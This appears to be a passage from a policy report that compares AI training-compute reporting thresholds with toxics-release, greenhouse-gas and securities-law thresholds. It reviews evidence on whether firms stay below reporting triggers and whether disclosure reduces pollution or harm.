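GPT-5 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* gives two reasons for the smaller total. OpenAI got better returns from reasoning training than from more pre-training, and it could not yet expand reasoning training enough to match GPT-4.5's overall compute. The timing also makes it unlikely that OpenAI was avoiding a reporting threshold. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Trump had revoked the federal order and before Newsom signed SB 53, so no American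 law imposed duties at 10^26 operations. The European threshold was in force, but a model near GPT-4.5's size would have been well above it even with less training compute.

Anthropic's behaviour would be strange for a company trying to avoid the rules. It supported SB 53, made the December disclosure voluntarily, and has asked for a lower threshold that it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. It would also have gained little, because keeping some models below the threshold removes only the duties specific to those models. A company that has never crossed the threshold has more to gain, since it can avoid SB 53 entirely, but Kaplan's disclosure provides no information about such companies.

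Exact compute totals would help to show whether companies stay below the threshold for efficiency or to avoid reporting, because a company that cares only about efficiency has no reason to prefer 0.98 × 10^26 operations to 1.02 × 10^26. Kaplan's remark that many Claude models used considerably less than the threshold is some evidence against avoidance, but the leading companies publish too few totals to test whether models cluster just below it.

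Internal records would be more useful. If they showed that a company had planned a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, had the chips available and expected the extra training to pay for itself, but cut the run after its lawyers read the bill, efficiency would not explain the decision. Records could also show that a company moved work out of the compute count soon after a regulator published a definition, for example by training a larger teacher model and distilling it when it had previously trained its products directly. That timing would suggest avoidance, whereas the same change a year earlier would look like ordinary engineering. Outside researchers cannot get these records, but the European Commission can demand documents from providers, and California's Attorney General could seek them in an investigation.

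## Chemical pollution and the US Toxics Release Inventory

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals for every year since 1987, so researchers know far more about pollution than about training compute. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which names each plant and each chemical. Like the AI laws, the TRI uses a proxy to trigger reporting, the amount of a chemical that a plant handles. According to the EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*, reported releases fell by 54% over 25 years while the American economy grew by 75%. It is much less clear how much of that fall was real, whether reporting caused it and how much it reduced harm.

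### A trigger that measures use

Congress created the inventory through the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, after two accidents. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, which killed an estimated 2,000 people and injured 100,000. Soon afterwards a pesticide release in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Lori Bennear (then publishing as Lori Snyder) recounts this history in a paper in EPA's workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004).

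A plant has to report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical in a calendar year. The threshold is 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) for a chemical the plant makes, imports or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it "otherwise uses", such as a cleaning solvent. The government lowered the first threshold in stages, from 75,000 pounds for 1987 to 50,000 for 1988 and 25,000 from 1989 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Thresholds for reporting*, 2010). The list of chemicals has grown from about 300 to more than 600. EPA has also added industries such as mining and power generation, and according to EPA guidance, the agency's head can extend reporting to a specific plant because of a chemical's toxicity. The European Commission has a similar power to designate an AI model that falls below its compute threshold.

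As with training compute, the total depends on what is counted. EPA's *EPCRA Section 313 Chemical List For Reporting Year 2025* (2026) includes only a tenth of the ammonia dissolved in water, and it includes sulfuric acid only when it is airborne. Plants can generally ignore a chemical that makes up less than 1% of a mixture, or less than 0.1% for some chemicals, such as benzene.

The trigger is based on how much of a chemical a plant uses, but the report covers how much it releases. Suppose one factory processes 30,000 pounds of a solvent in sealed equipment and loses 50 pounds, while another cleans metal parts with 9,000 pounds of the same solvent, all of which evaporates. Only the first has to report, although the second releases 180 times as much. Plants can work out their use more easily, from purchase records, and a plant that had to measure its releases to find out whether it should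 report them would already have done most of the work of reporting. But a trigger based on use also lets a plant leave the inventory without reducing its releases.

### Lower triggers, and a short form

A 25,000-pound trigger makes little sense for a substance that is dangerous in small amounts and stays in the environment. EPA's final rule *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999) lowered the triggers for certain chemicals that break down slowly and accumulate in living things. In January 2001, according to the Mercatus Center, EPA cut the trigger for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100. EPA also does not let plants ignore low concentrations of PBT chemicals in mixtures.

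Mercatus Center's *TRI Reporting of Lead and Lead Compounds* criticized EPA's lead rule because the agency had not calculated how many releases different triggers would capture, or how much risk those releases posed, despite having extensive information about lead. The objection applies equally to the AI thresholds.

In 2006 EPA let more plants use a short form, on which a plant names a chemical but gives no quantities. Until then a plant could use the form only if its releases and other waste of the chemical came to no more than 500 pounds a year. EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule* raised the limit to 5,000 pounds, of which up to 2,000 could be releases. It also opened the form to some users of persistent chemicals, provided they released none. A plant releasing 1,900 pounds a year could therefore stop publishing the figure, and the total of reported releases would have fallen by 1,900 pounds.

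Congress reversed the change in March 2009. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Form A Eligibility Revisions* restored the 500-pound limit and barred the short form for persistent chemicals.

### Share prices and emissions

Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995. The reporting threshold for facilities that made or processed a chemical was halved in the same period, so the fall did not result from a narrower law. EPA called the inventory a "tremendously successful program". But there is no comparable record from before 1987, so it is unclear whether releases were already falling.

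The best-known evidence that publication mattered comes from the stock market. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns on the day EPA released the first figures in June 1989, meaning that their shares returned less than their usual relationship with the market would predict. On average, these companies lost $4.1 million in stock value. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

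This shows that the figures were news to investors, but not that any company polluted less as a result. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, followed the companies whose shares fell most that day and found that they later reduced their emissions more than others in the same industry. An industry-wide cause, such as a recession or a new regulation, is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison does less to rule out the possibility that these companies had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate, or that they overestimated their emissions in their first reports and then corrected them.

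If investors did cause the reductions, they were able to only because the reports were public. Investors could not have reacted to the confidential answers AI companies gave the Commerce Department in 2024.

Newer research suggests that neighbours use the inventory too, although earlier studies found that it did not affect households' behaviour. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) examined millions of property sales around March 2000, when power stations and other polluting industries joined the inventory, and found that nearby house prices fell immediately. However, publicity is uneven. Campa's *Press and Leaks* (2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that the press covered a plant's emissions more if there were more newspapers nearby.

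It is still hard to say how much of the national decline was due to disclosure. Bui observed in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the existing evidence consisted mainly of stock-market studies. Companies gave mixed accounts. In another paper in EPA's 2004 proceedings, Kraft, Abel and Stephan cite an early-1990s survey in which plants most often attributed their reductions to complying with regulations and protecting employees' health. In a different survey, over half of corporate leaders said pressure from community activists had affected what their companies did.

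According to EPA, electric utilities cut their air releases by 138 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, more than half of the national reduction of 245 million. Only power stations that burn coal or oil have to report, so one that switches entirely to gas leaves the inventory. It does emit less acid, but fuel prices and air-pollution rules are more likely reasons for the switch than the reporting duty. Adding an industry to the inventory raises the totals. Reported releases rose by 1% in 2022, which EPA (2024) attributes to natural gas processors, many of which were reporting for the first time.

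### Plants that disappear from the data

When a plant's use of a chemical drops below the reporting threshold, its releases of that chemical are no longer listed in the inventory, and anyone who adds up the reports counts them as zero. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts could have come from this effect. The 2004 version of her paper describes the method in full.

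She chose Massachusetts because its records are unusually good. Plants there must report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and the state's form includes an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical. The trigger is also simpler, because once a plant exceeds a federal trigger for one chemical, it must report every listed chemical of which it handles more than 10,000 pounds in total.

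Bennear examined 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant reported a chemical one year but not the next. The plant gave a reason in 1,271 cases. In two-thirds of those, it said that it still used the chemical, but in an amount below the reporting threshold. The plant had substituted a different chemical in only 87 cases, and had eliminated the chemical without a substitute in 60.

For the plants that gave no reason, she estimated the probability that they had dropped below the trigger. She based this on the plants that had answered, taking into account how far above the trigger each plant had been, how much it had released, its industry and the year. Plants that had been close to the trigger were more likely to have dropped below it. She treated a plant that hadn't answered as still using the chemical if that probability was above 50%, which added 1,786 cases.

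The last step was to estimate the missing releases. Suppose a plant released 1,000 pounds of a chemical on its own site in the last year it reported. Bennear made three different assumptions about what it did next:

- It released nothing, which is what the official totals imply.
- Its releases kept falling at the average rate for plants still reporting, about 20% a year for on-site releases. It would have released 800 pounds in the first missing year and 640 in the second.
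- It went on releasing 1,000 pounds every year.

She included only chemicals and industries that the state's law had covered from the start, so that later additions would not distort the trend. The table shows the declines from 1991 to 1999. Total releases include waste that plants sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling.

| Assumption about missing releases | Fall in total releases | Fall in on-site releases |
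|---|---|---|
| Zero | 54% | 71% |
| Falling at the average rate | 36% | 65% |
| Constant | 31% | 38% |

At most, about 23 of the 54 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the apparent fall in total releases, came from plants that had stopped reporting but were still polluting. This upper limit assumes that a plant's releases stayed constant after it stopped reporting, but a plant that has cut its use of a chemical has probably cut its releases somewhat. When Bennear counted only plants that had said they were below the trigger, the limit fell to 15%. The assumption of constant releases does have some support. In 287 cases, a plant dropped below the trigger and later reported the chemical again, and its releases were then 796 pounds higher, on average, than when it had stopped reporting.

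Even under the worst assumption, pollution in Massachusetts fell by almost a third. The inventory correctly showed a decline but may have greatly overstated it.

Bennear's results don't prove that plants avoided the trigger on purpose. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds is more likely than one that uses 50,000 to fall below the 10,000-pound trigger for any reason, including a slow year. A bunching analysis isn't possible because plants below the trigger don't report their use. Whatever the reason a plant falls below the trigger, its releases are missing from the totals.

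Comparisons between plants are distorted more than the trend is. Bennear ranked plants by their releases and divided them into four equal groups. In the worst case, two-thirds of the plants in the group that appeared cleanest belonged in a dirtier one, while only a quarter of those in the dirtiest group belonged in a cleaner one. Her published estimate is that up to 45% of all the rankings could be wrong, but the counts in the 2004 version imply 55%, because 45% is the share of rankings that stay the same. Either way, a regulator could use the inventory to find the worst polluters but should be wary of using it to reward the cleanest plants.

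The national error could be larger or smaller than the one in Massachusetts. Federal triggers are higher than the state's, so more pollution can go unreported. But leaving small plants out of the data matters less nationally, because so much of the pollution comes from large ones. The average plant elsewhere reported about seven times as much as the average Massachusetts plant, and in 1999 just 50 of about 21,000 plants accounted for 31% of all reported releases.

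### Checking reports against the air

Plants that do report may get their figures wrong. They estimate many of their releases instead of measuring them, and EPA audits only a small number of reports each year. A plant that changes how it estimates releases can report a decrease even when its actual releases stay the same.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always record matching reductions. The monitors are a valuable check because the plants do not control them, but they also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, so a real reduction at one factory may barely affect their readings.

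Their second check used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers beginning with the digit d is:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many data sets should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that if higher first digits were progressively less common in the monitor readings for a chemical, the same should be true of the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test cannot distinguish fraud from careless rounding, or identify which plants misreported.

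Reporting may have improved since then. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) also used Benford's law, took advantage of a change in regulation, and found that the lead figures had become more accurate.

### Pounds and harm

Even a complete and accurate total would not measure harm, because it adds together chemicals of very different toxicity and counts a pound released in rural Oklahoma the same as a pound released in Manhattan. For 2023, facilities reported 3.3 billion pounds of releases, about two-thirds of it disposed of on land, largely by metal mines. A change in how much rock a few mines dig up can therefore move the total enough to hide a change in air pollution affecting millions of people.

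EPA developed its Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators model to correct for this. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* describes it as a way to compare the potential impacts of releases. The model combines the reported pounds with information about how toxic a chemical is, how it breaks down and how many people it may reach. In simplified form:

risk score = pounds released × toxicity weight × exposure

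The score is useful for comparing plants or years, but it is not a count of illnesses.

Suppose a factory replaces most of solvent A with a smaller amount of solvent B, which is 200 times as toxic per pound, and exposure stays the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent A released (toxicity weight 1) | 20,000 lb | 8,000 lb | −60% |
| Solvent B released (toxicity weight 200) | 100 lb | 300 lb | +200% |
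| Total pounds | 20,100 | 8,300 | −59% |
| Toxicity-weighted total | 40,000 | 68,000 | +70% |

By weight, the factory has cut its pollution by more than half. Weighted by toxicity, its pollution has become 70% worse.

The weighted figure is correct only if the factory reports both chemicals. If it uses 60,000 pounds of A a year but never more than 9,000 pounds of B, it is above the trigger for A and below the trigger for B. The inventory then lists only the factory's releases of solvent A, and its risk score falls by 60% while the danger rises by 70%. EPA's model cannot correct for this, because it has no reported release of B to weight. A lower trigger for B would solve the problem, as EPA's 100-pound trigger did for many users of lead, but the agency first has to know that B is dangerous.

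## Greenhouse gas reporting by large emitters

The trigger for the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program is unusually close to the harm, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. Toxic chemicals, by contrast, can differ greatly in how dangerous they are per pound. Most facilities must report to EPA if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. A factory can't get below the threshold just by switching to a smaller amount of a more harmful gas, because each tonne of that gas counts for more.

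### A few large sources

The threshold roughly equals the yearly emissions from the energy use of 2,200 homes. EPA chose it after looking at other programmes, including California's, which used the same threshold, and voluntary ones that used 10,000 tonnes.

Emissions are so concentrated in large facilities that the exact reporting threshold matters little. In 2022, according to EPA, the 631 facilities that each emitted over a million tonnes made up about 8% of the roughly 8,000 in the programme but accounted for 67% of the 2.69 billion tonnes reported. A threshold of a million tonnes would therefore have removed over 90% of the reports while still covering two-thirds of the emissions. Lowering the programme's actual threshold would have added little, since a thousand more facilities emitting 20,000 tonnes each would have raised the total by less than 1%.

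The reporting facilities produce about half of national emissions. Much of the rest comes from cars, homes and other sources too small to report. EPA covers these indirectly by requiring about 1,000 suppliers of fuels and industrial gases to report what they sell. CSIS's *Beyond Climate Policy* puts the combined coverage of facilities and suppliers at 85–90% of national emissions.

A facility can leave the programme only after its emissions have been below 25,000 tonnes for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three (Yang, Muller and Liang 2021, *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*). It must resume reporting if its emissions reach 25,000 tonnes again. The wait before leaving largely avoids the problem Bennear found in Massachusetts, where plants dropped out of the toxics data as soon as they fell below the reporting threshold. Small reductions are also a poor way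 to avoid reporting, because a plant that goes from 26,000 tonnes to 24,000 has to keep filing for years.

### Private reports and public ones

Facilities started measuring their emissions in 2010 and sent EPA their first reports in 2011, but EPA did not publish any until January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, used this delay to separate the effect of reporting to a regulator from the effect of publication.

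His control group was Canadian facilities, which had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. Canada's economy and energy markets are closely tied to those of the United States. He followed both groups from 2010 to 2013, leaving out power plants, municipal waste sites and California, where other rules or local conditions could have distorted the comparison. Emissions in the two groups followed similar trends until EPA published the data. American facilities then cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones.

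Companies do not seem to have cut emissions by producing less, since emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%, although this result was no longer statistically significant once Tomar added all his control variables. They also did not simply move production abroad, since the reductions were concentrated in industries where that is difficult, such as cement.

Measuring emissions and reporting them privately had no significant effect on emissions. Most facilities had no carbon dioxide figures from before 2010, so Tomar estimated them from carbon monoxide, which many facilities already reported and which comes from burning the same fuels. These estimates are rough, explaining only 42% of the variation when he checked them against actual figures. But his confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of 11%, so private reporting probably did not reduce emissions as much as publication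 did.

This is discouraging for confidential AI reporting, such as the Commerce Department's 2024 survey and the summaries of internal risks that developers send to California. If AI companies respond as factories did, reporting a risk to an official will not by itself lead them to reduce it. However, EPA collected the data mainly to inform future climate policy, and an agency that questions a company about a worrying report might get a stronger response.

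Facilities certify their own figures, and EPA checks them electronically. EPA can fine facilities up to $37,500 a day for violations, but it had not taken any enforcement action when Tomar wrote. He thinks misreporting is unlikely to explain his results, because facilities would also have had to falsify their carbon monoxide figures.

### Comparison with peers and pressure from investors

Tomar found more evidence that the reductions came from benchmarking than from outside pressure, which SMU Cox, his business school, says he had expected to be the cause. In benchmarking, managers compare their plant with similar ones and discover that it is doing badly. The programme's data suit this comparison because they often cover individual boilers and furnaces. A cement manufacturer that knows roughly how much a local competitor produces can work out which of them burns more fuel per tonne.

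His best test uses the delay in publication again. In 2012, managers could see their competitors' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Plants made larger cuts in 2012 if the 2010 figures showed them to be dirtier than similar plants in their state. If those plants had been catching up anyway, the more recent 2011 figures should have predicted the cuts at least as well, but they did not. Plants whose owners often looked up other companies' financial filings also cut their emissions by about 7 percentage points more than the rest. This is weaker evidence, because companies that study their rivals may be better managed in other ways.

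Managers may also have worried about future laws. Emissions fell by about 5 percentage points more in states whose senators had supported more climate legislation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. Share prices of the companies with the highest emissions for their size did not react differently when EPA published the data, whereas investors had reacted to the first toxics figures in 1989. None of the 766 letters EPA received about the proposed rule's section on ordinary fuel burning came from investors.

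Since October 2013, a British rule has required companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange to state their total emissions in their annual reports, which investors do read. This trigger is entity-based because it depends on a company's legal status, not on how much it emits. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries. Their data were unusually good because the EU's carbon market required independent checks of each plant's emissions both before and after the rule.

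The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins. Anyone could already have added up a company's emissions from the public register of plants, so the rule only made the total easier to find. The size of the effect is uncertain. Downar and colleagues estimated 14–18% in an earlier version of their paper, and their final estimate rises to 17–19% if temporary shutdowns count as responses to the rule. The effect also seems to have been temporary, since the gap closed after about two years. The rule may only have led British companies to make cuts sooner than the others did.

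American power plants, which Tomar left out, provide some evidence for investor pressure. Yang and colleagues compared plants in the reporting programme with exempt ones between 2004 and 2018. Plants that had to report cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by 7% relative to exempt plants, and the reduction was 10% at plants owned by publicly traded companies. But in other industries, Tomar found larger cuts at facilities whose owners were not publicly traded. Benchmarking therefore has better support than investor pressure, although almost all the evidence for benchmarking comes from one study.

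### Emissions at exempt plants

The power plant study also found that companies with both reporting and exempt plants reduced emission rates at the plants that had to report, but rates at their exempt plants rose by 25–56%. In a later version for the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, Yang, Muller and Liang conclude that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

Suppose a company has one plant of each kind and both keep producing the same amount of electricity:

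| | Before (tonnes) | After (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting plant | 100,000 | 93,000 | −7% |
| Exempt plant | 16,000 | 22,400 | +40% |
| Total | 116,000 | 115,400 | −0.5% |

The public would see a fall of 7%, although the company's emissions had hardly changed.

The threshold also limits how much companies can shift emissions to exempt plants. An exempt plant has to start reporting once it reaches 25,000 tonnes, so a single one could not absorb the 70,000 tonnes from a 7% cut at a plant that emits a million. Since most emissions come from very large plants, such shifting is unlikely to have cancelled out a 7% reduction nationally. It could still explain why individual companies with smaller plants made no progress overall.

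There are reasons to doubt the 7% figure. Natural gas became cheap during these years, and coal and oil plants in the programme were more likely than exempt ones to change fuel. Yang and colleagues reply that the threshold is arbitrary, so cheap gas should not have affected plants just above it differently from plants just below. But their main comparison is not limited to plants near the threshold. Assuming the sample's average emission rate, a quarter of the observations come from plants that emitted more than 40 times the threshold. A plant that large has much more to gain from cheaper fuel than a small backup generator. The company-level result is also uncertain, because the control group, companies with no reporting plant, made up only 7% of the observations in the 2021 sample.

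Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied companies across the programme and found that reporting lowered their emissions relative to the size of the business (carbon intensity) but did not reduce their total emissions. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so a company can become more efficient and still do more damage if it grows.

### Looking for bunching

There appears to be no published study of whether facilities bunch just below 25,000 tonnes. The programme's own data are poorly suited to testing this, because most facilities below the threshold do not report and those that do are unusual. According to EPA's *Why did some facilities that have emissions below 25,000 metric tons CO2e*, they include former large emitters that cannot yet stop reporting, many power plants and refineries that must report whatever they emit, and landfills that generate over 25,000 tonnes but capture some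 of it. An apparent cluster at 24,000 tonnes could result from these rules alone.

A researcher would need emissions figures from another source that covers facilities on both sides of the threshold. Such figures exist for power plants, but many power plants cannot avoid reporting by emitting less. The threshold matters more for factories, but Tomar's carbon monoxide method is far too imprecise to distinguish 24,000 tonnes from 26,000.

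Facilities probably have little reason to bunch just below the threshold. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a critic of the programme, calculates from EPA's estimate that compliance costs less than $37,000 per reporter, and a facility already in the programme would have to stay below the threshold for years to save that money. Tomar also found that facilities that eventually left had cut their emissions by about a third. Some may have wanted to avoid reporting, but a cut that large looks more like a change of fuel or a fall in production than an attempt to get just below a threshold. A new facility has more reason to stay small, and this evidence doesn't cover facilities that never joined.

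### The proposal to end reporting

In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 source categories. The exception is the petroleum sector, which the agency is treating separately, according to NAM's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. In February 2026 EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October but left the rest of the proposal for later. The agency expected to complete the repeal by October, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026).

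The proposal was still contested in August. Some reporting companies wanted to keep the programme. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes the oil and gas industry as trying to save the system while weakening its methane rules. C2ES (2025), a climate policy group, had told EPA that companies use the data to compare their performance and find ways to save energy. That fits Tomar's explanation, although the group was arguing against repeal.

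Ending the programme would be a poor test of what reporting had achieved, because the government is removing other climate rules at the same time. In February 2026, EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it (EPA, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In September, EPA (2026) repealed most of the Biden administration's greenhouse gas requirements for power plants and proposed to rescind the remaining standards. If emissions then rose, the increase might be unrelated to the end of reporting. Companies that had cut emissions because they expected stricter laws would also have less reason to continue, whether or not they still had to report.

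Repeal would also end the collection of data needed to study its effects. Researchers could still estimate power plants' emissions from the fuel use they report to the Energy Department, but those plants are also the most affected by the September decision. For factories, a better approach might be to compare states that have their own reporting rules, such as the New York rules ESG News describes, with states that have none, if researchers could find a measure that covers both.

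Reporting might have reduced emissions even if they did not rise after it ended. A factory that bought a more efficient boiler after learning from a competitor's figures would not switch back to a worse one just because those figures were no longer published.

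## Company size thresholds in US securities law

American securities law offers unusually good evidence on whether firms shrink to avoid a reporting duty. Public companies must state their size in their annual reports whether they are above or below a threshold, so researchers can count the companies on both sides. By contrast, most facilities below the greenhouse gas reporting threshold are missing from that programme's data. Securities law also provides some of the best evidence that mandatory disclosure can be worth its cost.

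### What investors gained in 1964

From 1934, companies listed on a stock exchange had to publish regular accounts and other information for shareholders. In 1964 Congress extended the rules to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of an exchange. At first, this meant companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders.

*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the share prices of companies affected by the 1964 amendments with those of similar exchange-listed companies that were not affected. Shares in the most affected companies returned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. They returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than expected between the first proposal and the date the law took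 effect. The 3.5% estimate is more reliable because other events had less time to affect prices over those few weeks.

Investors evidently thought the rules were worth more than they cost. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of insiders, who had fewer chances to enrich themselves once outsiders could read the accounts, so the gain does not measure the benefit to society. If publishing the same information voluntarily would have raised the companies' value this much, managers who withheld it were probably not acting purely for their shareholders.

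### Section 404 and the $75 million threshold

The evidence is less favourable for a later rule, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls (the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts) and an outside auditor to report on them.

Section 404 was supposed to cover every public company, but in May 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave companies with a public float below $75 million more time to comply. Public float is the market value of the shares not owned by directors, officers or large shareholders. Larger companies began to comply in late 2004, while the SEC kept postponing the deadline for small ones. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted small companies from the auditor's report, though not from the managers' assessment.

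Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used the delay to compare companies whose float was just above $75 million in 2004 with companies just below. Some had manipulated their float to get under the threshold, which would have biased a simple comparison. To avoid this bias, Iliev used each company's float in 2002, before it could have reacted to the rule, to predict which side of the threshold it would be on in 2004.

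Section 404 raised audit fees by 98%. It also made reported earnings more conservative, meaning companies were less inclined to overstate their profits, as Congress had intended. But on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

These results come from the first year of compliance, when auditors were scarce and managers had little official guidance. They also apply only to companies near $75 million. Much of the cost is fixed, and one industry estimate put it at about 0.5% of revenue for a multibillion-dollar company but said it could approach 3% for a small one. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed the wider research in *SOX after Ten Years* and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved since the Act, but they found only weak evidence that the Act was responsible. They considered its net effect on society still unknown.

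The contrast with 1964 probably arises because the earlier law gave investors accounts that many companies had not been publishing, whereas Section 404 added another check on accounts they could already read. That check was disproportionately expensive for small companies.

### How companies stayed small

A company near the threshold had a strong reason not to cross it, because going back was hard. Until December 2005, a company whose float had passed $75 million could leave the stricter category only if both its float and its revenue stayed below $25 million for two years in a row. Companies could also prepare for the test easily, since it used the float on a single day each year, the last business day of the second fiscal quarter.

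Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, looked for signs that companies were keeping their float down. They compared 1999–2001, before the Act, with 2003–2005, using slightly larger companies that had to comply as the control group. According to their 2008 draft, the Act made exempt companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later. The draft also estimates how companies kept their float down, and it treats a company as near the threshold if its float is at least $45 million.

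| Action | Estimated change | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Lower by 3.3% of total assets at exempt companies near the threshold than at smaller ones | – |
| Paying dividends or buying back shares in a given year | 1.9 points more likely, and a further 3.2 points near the threshold | 9.8% |
| Number of shares owned by outsiders | About 4% lower near the threshold than at smaller exempt companies | – |
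| Bad news as a share of good and bad news, second quarter | 29 points higher | 22% |
| Reporting higher earnings than a year before, second quarter | 5.4 points less likely | 51% |

The last two actions could depress the share price just before the annual test. The evidence on bad news is the thinnest, coming from only 175 company-quarters of press releases. Earnings also rebounded unusually strongly in the third quarter, which suggests that managers had shifted profits from the second quarter to the third. Companies normally announce second-quarter earnings after the test date, but Gao and colleagues argue that these earnings could still affect the price, because share prices tend to anticipate earnings.

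They do not try to establish why managers wanted to stay below the threshold. Managers may have been saving shareholders' money, or avoiding controls that would have limited what they could get away with. In the second case, the companies that avoided the rule would be the ones that most needed it.

### Inferring the cost from the bunching

Companies that want weaker rules have an incentive to exaggerate what compliance costs them. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, inferred the cost from how far companies would go to avoid it. They studied three thresholds, all based on public float:

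- $25 million, below which small companies could publish shorter reports from 1992
- $75 million, for section 404 and earlier filing deadlines
- $700 million, above which newly listed companies lose a set of exemptions that Congress created in 2012

They found more companies than expected just below each threshold while it was in force. Their 2022 draft, which describes the method in detail, reports no such excess in years without the rule or at arbitrary values that triggered no rule.

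The next step is to work out how far companies were willing to shrink. A company cannot hold its float at exactly $74.9 million, because its share price moves every day, so the excess is a broad bulge and not a spike. Ewens and colleagues measure the whole bulge:

Δ = √(2A ÷ f)

Here f is the share of companies per million dollars of float that would be at the threshold without the rule. A is the area between two curves that show the proportion of companies below each size, one with the rule and one without it. Δ is the most a company would shrink. For the $75 million threshold it was about $20 million, so shrinking and complying must have cost the same for a company that would otherwise have had a float of $95 million.

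Ewens and colleagues found that companies shrank mainly by replacing equity with debt. Other researchers had already developed a formula for the cost of too much debt. It implies that shrinking a company's float from $95 million to $75 million costs $122,000 a year, which is therefore the estimated yearly cost of complying. At a discount rate of 7%, paying that forever is equivalent to losing about $1.7 million today, or 1.8% of the $95 million float.

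The published range of net costs for companies near the three thresholds is 1.2–1.8% of market value. For the median public company, which is subject to several sets of rules, the estimate is 4.3%, or 2.1–6.3% under different assumptions. These figures are net of benefits to the company, such as cheaper capital, but not of benefits to anyone else, including investors who avoid a fraud. A high figure therefore does not show that a rule is a mistake.

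The estimates assume that, without the rule, company sizes would be distributed as they were in other years, and that the formula for the cost of debt is right for small companies. To extend the estimates from companies near a threshold to the median company, Ewens and colleagues also assume that compliance costs rise with size in the same way as audit fees and the costs companies report in surveys. Finally, the estimates assume that managers act in shareholders' interests. If managers avoided audits for selfish reasons, the estimates would overstate the rule's cost.

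### A company at $74 million

Suppose a company with a float of $74 million is considering an expansion. It can cancel the project, go ahead and comply with section 404, or go ahead and borrow money to buy back shares so that its float stays just under $75 million. In the 2022 draft's model, the yearly cost of the last option is proportional to:

(S − 75)² ÷ S

S is the float, in millions of dollars, that the company would otherwise have. The table scales this cost so that it equals $122,000 at a float of $95 million. It assumes that the expansion raises the company's value by as much as it raises the float, and converts that gain to a yearly figure at 7%.

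| Float after expanding | Yearly gain from expanding | Yearly cost of complying | Yearly cost of borrowing to stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $420,000 | $122,000 | $9,000 |
| $95 million | $1,470,000 | $122,000 | $122,000 |
| $110 million | $2,520,000 | $122,000 | $323,000 |

A company does best to expand and borrow if it would grow to $80 million, and to expand and comply if it would grow to $110 million. Cancelling the expansion is the worst choice in every row. It would make sense only if the company could not easily borrow and the expansion were worth less than the cost of complying.

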